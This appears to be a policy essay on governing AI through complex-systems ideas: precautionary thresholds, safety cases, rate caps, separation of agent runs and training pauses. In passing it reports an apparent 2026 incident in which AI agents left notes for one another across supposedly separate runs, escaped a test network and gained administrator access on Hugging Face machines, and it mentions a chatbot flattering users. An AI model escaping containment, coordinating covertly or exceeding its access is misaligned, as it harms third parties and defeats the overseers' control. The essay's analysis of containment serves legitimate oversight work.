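Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, consider how to govern a system that changes quickly and has a short history, whereas bank regulators could learn from earlier crises. They argue that AI systems resemble epidemics and power grids, in which small changes can have large effects and failures spread from one network to another. Regulators may not understand such a system until it is too late to change much.

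The proposal for "complexity-compatible" governance has three requirements. Regulators should be able to act early and across many organisations at once, their institutions should change the rules as they learn, and they should set thresholds that prompt action on incomplete evidence. The main analogy is a pandemic, in which closing a border does the most good before anyone knows how dangerous the disease is. The case for drastic action can therefore weaken as the evidence improves, because there is less left to protect.

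Kolt and colleagues give the example of a regulator that tightens safety standards on the interim results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, without waiting for the final results. They do not put numbers on it, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the final results are six weeks away and extra safeguards cost $10 million a week. If the danger is real, acting now limits the damage to $10 million, while waiting lets it grow. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Acting now is cheaper on average if

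p × (damage after six weeks − damage now) > $60 million

| How the damage grows | Damage after six weeks | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| By $10 million a week | $70 million | 100% |
| Doubles every two weeks | $80 million | 86% |
| Doubles every week | $640 million | 9.5% |
| Doubles twice a week | $41 billion | 0.15% |

The regulator then needs an estimate of p. Suppose that before the test, experts thought 5 per cent of such models were dangerous, and that a worrying interim result appears for 60 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. After such a result, p is

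(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24 per cent

The regulator should act if the damage doubles every week and wait if it doubles every two weeks. When it does act, it will be wrong about three times in four, even though the policy is right. The policy is hard to sustain because, after a few false alarms, companies will complain about the cost and staff will start to explain alerts away, as OpenAI's responders may have done on 27 June.

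Critics usually say precaution fails a cost-benefit test because people lose whatever the delayed technology would have given them. Kolt and colleagues reply that delaying safeguards multiplies the costs of a spreading failure, while adopting them early only adds to costs. The table supports this reply when growth is fast, but the result depends heavily on the growth rate, and a regulator that knew the rate would already understand a good deal about the system. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to others, which is a reasonable first guide but does not give a doubling time.

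Kolt and colleagues also favor open-ended standards, which let a regulator decide what evidence is enough, because nobody can list every contingency. This fits poorly with their third requirement. The FAA had wide discretion to ground the 737 MAX but waited. A threshold would be harder to ignore if it specified the test result, the action that follows and an official who must explain in writing any decision not to act. AI developers already have thresholds for dangerous abilities, but each company usually decides for itself when a model has crossed one. A public threshold of the kind Kolt and colleagues describe is still a proposal.

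### Rules that change and authorities that overlap

Any threshold also gives people a reason to stay just below it. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and sell a model about as capable as one that crosses it. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that AI rules based on risk categories often move harm instead of removing it. Companies split products up, rename them or pass the risky step to a customer, and still look compliant. He wants regulators to treat every rule as an experiment by mapping the people and incentives involved, simulating how everyone might respond, and revising the rule when the results come in.

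Paz thinks finer risk categories would not solve the problem because the risk comes from the interactions, not the product. But a map of those interactions is itself a fuller view of the system, and someone has to know enough to draw it. A simulation of Facebook's 2018 ranking change would have predicted outrage only if it had modeled politicians rewriting their posts in response. Companies also need to know what the law will be next year. Paz's proposal is more useful as a reason to check whether a new rule has moved harm elsewhere than as a complete method of regulation.

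*Emergent Engineering* (Krakauer, 2019) proposes making use of people's adaptability. Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, contrasts this with classical engineering, which makes parts as predictable as possible. A vaccine prompts the immune system to produce nearly all of the immunity, and an auction lets a seller find a price without knowing what the goods are worth to anyone. Drawing on such cases, he advises changing incentives instead of dictating behaviour, tolerating errors that average out, and aiming for an acceptable range of results instead of a single best one.

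This approach has worked well in medicine and markets, but researchers test a vaccine on thousands of volunteers before giving it to millions. Facebook and OpenAI also steered by changing incentives, and Facebook ended up with angrier politicians and OpenAI with a chatbot that flattered its users. Errors average out only when they are largely independent, which is doubtful for thousands of agents that run on the same model. Krakauer's advice therefore works best where a designer can test an incentive on a small scale and abandon it if it fails.

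Another way to tolerate errors is to avoid relying on a single authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied *polycentric* systems, in which several overlapping bodies make decisions independently. When she and her colleagues compared American police forces in the 1970s, they found that small and medium-sized departments generally patrolled at least as well as large ones, while crime laboratories worked better when they served a wide area. Reformers who wanted to merge everything into one large force had wrongly assumed that overlap was wasteful.

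*Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* applies the idea to AI and treats overlapping institutions as a source of adaptability. *AI and resilience*, a 2026 editorial, similarly concludes that resilience "cannot be designed from a single vantage point". OpenAI's case gives this some support, because the Wikimedia Foundation found traces of the agents in its own records and California's attorney general asked questions that federal law did not address.

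Several authorities can each do their job and still leave a gap between them. In August 2019, a lightning strike triggered a power cut in Britain that disconnected more than a million customers for about 45 minutes. Judge and Elahi report in *Regulation fit-for-complexity* that the transmission network responded as designed and most other services recovered quickly. But the disturbance shut down 60 commuter trains, half of which could not restart until a technician arrived, and the railways cancelled 371 services that Friday evening. Neither an electricity regulator nor a rail regulator would normally study both the grid's frequency and how trains restart.

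Judge and Elahi want regulators to "navigate" complex systems instead of expecting to control them, and to combine a central authority with faster bodies closer to the work. Their report belongs to a programme on complex systems that the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Lloyd's Register Foundation started in 2019. The University of York's *Trends in regulating complex systems* gives a related reason for adaptive rules: a single judgement of whether an autonomous system is acceptable will not stay valid, so rules can go out of date just as audits do.

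Engineering X's *Safer Governance of Complex Systems* cites Dutch flood protection, the best-known working example. The Dutch review their main decisions every six years to account for new sea level estimates, and they try to keep later options open. Sea level rises slowly enough for that timetable, but the OpenAI incident took only two months to go from the first note to the break-in.

The rest of the programme's advice is hard to test. Its principles include a "systems mindset", inclusion and learning from failure, and the programme admits that questions remain about success rates. Engineering X's *Governance of Complex Systems* (2024) describes a meeting of 27 people from nine countries. Some thought regulation could adapt, while others called it a blunt tool. One participant remarked that advice to do more of something usually means doing less of something else, a caution that applies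 to most lists of principles.

### Limits on the system itself

Haldane and Madouros preferred outright limits to rules that put a price on risk, because limits depend less on getting the numbers right. They suggested capping the size of banks and strictly separating ordinary banking from investment banking. Governments have tried milder versions. Since 2019 the largest British banks have had to keep household deposits in a separate legal company. In the United States, the Volcker rule bars banks from most trading on their own account, but even a ban needs definitions and exceptions. The rule's consultation document was 298 pages long in 2012, and the final rule exceeded 900 pages with its explanations.

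An operator of AI agents can separate them, cap their number and speed, and halt them automatically. Separation reduces interactions the most. A group of 1,200 agents with one message board contains 719,400 possible pairs. If the operator divides them into 24 groups of 50 with no shared services, only 29,400 pairs can communicate, about 4 per cent as many. OpenAI thought it had separated its runs, so an operator has to test the separation by trying to pass a message across it. That test takes fairly little work and does not require anyone to guess what the agents might say.

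Limiting how fast agents can send requests to outside systems gives people time to act. An agent that makes ten requests a second gets through 10,000 in under 17 minutes, while one limited to a request a minute needs almost a week. The agents on Hugging Face's machines took 13 hours to gain administrator access, and a strict enough cap could have stretched that to days. A cap would slow useful agents just as much, so it makes more sense for hacking tests than for customer service. The operator must also enforce the cap outside the agents' reach, or the agents may find a way around it.

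An automatic halt needs a trigger that is easy to detect, such as any unexpected connection from a closed test network. Halting a test is easier than halting a stock market, because a market halt leaves investors waiting to sell when trading resumes. Suddenly stopping agents that run a hospital's systems or an electricity grid could be more dangerous than letting them continue, so the operator would need a safe state for them to return to. OpenAI and other companies use restricted networks and can stop runs, but no law in force in December 2026 sets general limits on the number or speed of a company's agents.

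An operator can also start small. *Magical systems thinking* (Works in Progress, 2025) revives a rule by the paediatrician John Gall, who argued in 1975 that complex systems only work if they grew out of simpler ones that worked. The electric grid began in 1881 with a few lamps and a water wheel in the English town of Godalming. Estonia introduced electronic identity cards for signing documents and filing taxes, then gradually added voting, prescriptions and most other state services. By contrast, HealthCare.gov was designed to connect 36 state insurance marketplaces and eight federal agencies at once, and it locked out millions of users at its launch.

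Works in Progress also describes how the engineer Jay Forrester steadied production at a General Electric refrigerator factory by studying its orders as one system. His later model of the world economy predicted that living standards would be falling by 2025, irreversibly in most scenarios. World output is now about five times what it was in 1970. Forrester was equally skilled in both cases, but the factory had four stages under one management, and he could test a change and correct it.

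Gall's rule is easy to overrate, because people forget the small systems that failed. CDOs and Facebook's feed also evolved from simpler versions that worked, and they still caused problems. Starting small only helps if problems appear while the system is still small. If one agent in 10,000 would think of leaving a note for others, a trial with 100 agents has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. The chance rises to about 10 per cent with 1,000 agents and 63 per cent with 10,000. An operator that grows in steps and looks for new behaviour at each one would probably find the problem before it has 30,000 agents, but probably not in the first trial.

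### Who has to prove that it is safe

Regulators usually have to show that something is dangerous before they can stop it. They can instead require the operator to submit a *safety case*, an argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations in the early 1990s, after the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator must explain what could go wrong and how it will prevent it, and cannot operate the installation until the regulator accepts the case.

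A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. As with Boeing, the people who knew the system best also had a contract to finish. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case's writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards they identified unresolved and missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

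Some researchers want AI developers to produce a safety case before a large training run. The simplest argument is that the model will be unable to cause a disaster. If testers try to get a model to do something dangerous 300 times and never succeed, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 attempts without a success. But before training there is no model to test, so developers can only extrapolate from smaller ones. Kolt and colleagues point out that specific new abilities have been very hard to predict in this way.

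A safety case before training would therefore have to rely mainly on containment. It would explain how the developer will detect an escape, who can stop the run and how outsiders have tested the barriers. OpenAI could have written such a case in spring 2026, and a sceptical reader would probably have asked whether separate runs shared any software. Google DeepMind's safety policy already provides for safety case reviews before some releases. None of the laws in force requires a safety case before a training run, so the strongest version of the idea is still only a proposal.

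### Pauses and rivals

In 2026 companies sometimes paused training without waiting until they fully understood their systems. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and it stopped training its most advanced models again for 11 days after the escape in September. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop training temporarily. But each pause was short and followed an incident, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

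On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on how fast they advance, and international cooperation between governments. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to set a pace. Evaluators have started work, but there is no enforceable agreement on speed. Competition law is one obstacle, since rivals that agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel. A government would probably have to authorise or impose the agreement.

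Opponents of pauses make a strong argument that a developer that stops may fall behind its rivals. A developer with a two-month lead can stop for two months and still be first, but if five developers are within two weeks of one another, any that stops for longer loses its place, perhaps to a less careful company. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but for this reason it dropped that promise in February 2026 for cases where it lacks a significant lead. The argument is weaker against short pauses to repair a known fault. It also supports a rule that binds every developer, though a rule in one country would not bind developers in another.

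Slowing down also harms people, but they are harder to identify. If a technology would save 1,000 lives a month, a six-month delay would mean 6,000 deaths that it could have prevented. Supporters of a delay should therefore say what they expect to learn or fix during it. Companies should be equally specific about the benefits they expect, because most of what they sell does not save lives and the most dangerous research models may never reach a customer.

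The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mostly by trying things, finding errors and recovering from them. He thought that people who must prove something safe in advance lose the knowledge that only trials provide. He preferred resilience to restriction for unknown dangers because money and skills can help with a threat nobody predicted. Backups, quick repairs and replaceable passwords are forms of resilience, and they would protect Hugging Face from criminals as well as from OpenAI's agents. But resilience depends on surviving the error, and it can let the operator benefit while others do the repairs, as Hugging Face's staff did for two weeks after someone else's experiment.

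### Giving a technology up

Perrow took the possibility of an unrecoverable error more seriously than Wildavsky did. At the end of *Normal Accidents* he sorted technologies by how catastrophic their accidents could be and how much it would cost to replace them. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants and air travel. He would restrict sea transport of dangerous cargoes and research on altering DNA, whose benefits justified some risk. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because he thought their accidents were unavoidable and could be catastrophic, and that their benefits did not justify that risk.

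Germany tested Perrow's advice to abandon nuclear power, closing its last nuclear power stations in 2023. The economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha studied the first large round of closures, after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. Perrow compared the technologies' worst accidents, but coal also kills people in normal operation. His method can count those deaths as a harm of replacing nuclear power, and his verdict looks doubtful once they are included.

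Nuclear weapons are a different case because the harm they could do has no comparable limit, but no nuclear-armed state wants to disarm while its rivals keep their weapons. South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up.

Perrow's test gives no clear answer for AI as a whole, because people disagree about how bad the worst accident could be and because AI covers everything from spam filters to agents that attack computers. The test is easier to apply to particular systems. For example, developers who train a very persistent model without its usual safeguards and run thousands of copies on connected machines risk considerable harm, and they could get much of the same information from a smaller or better isolated experiment.
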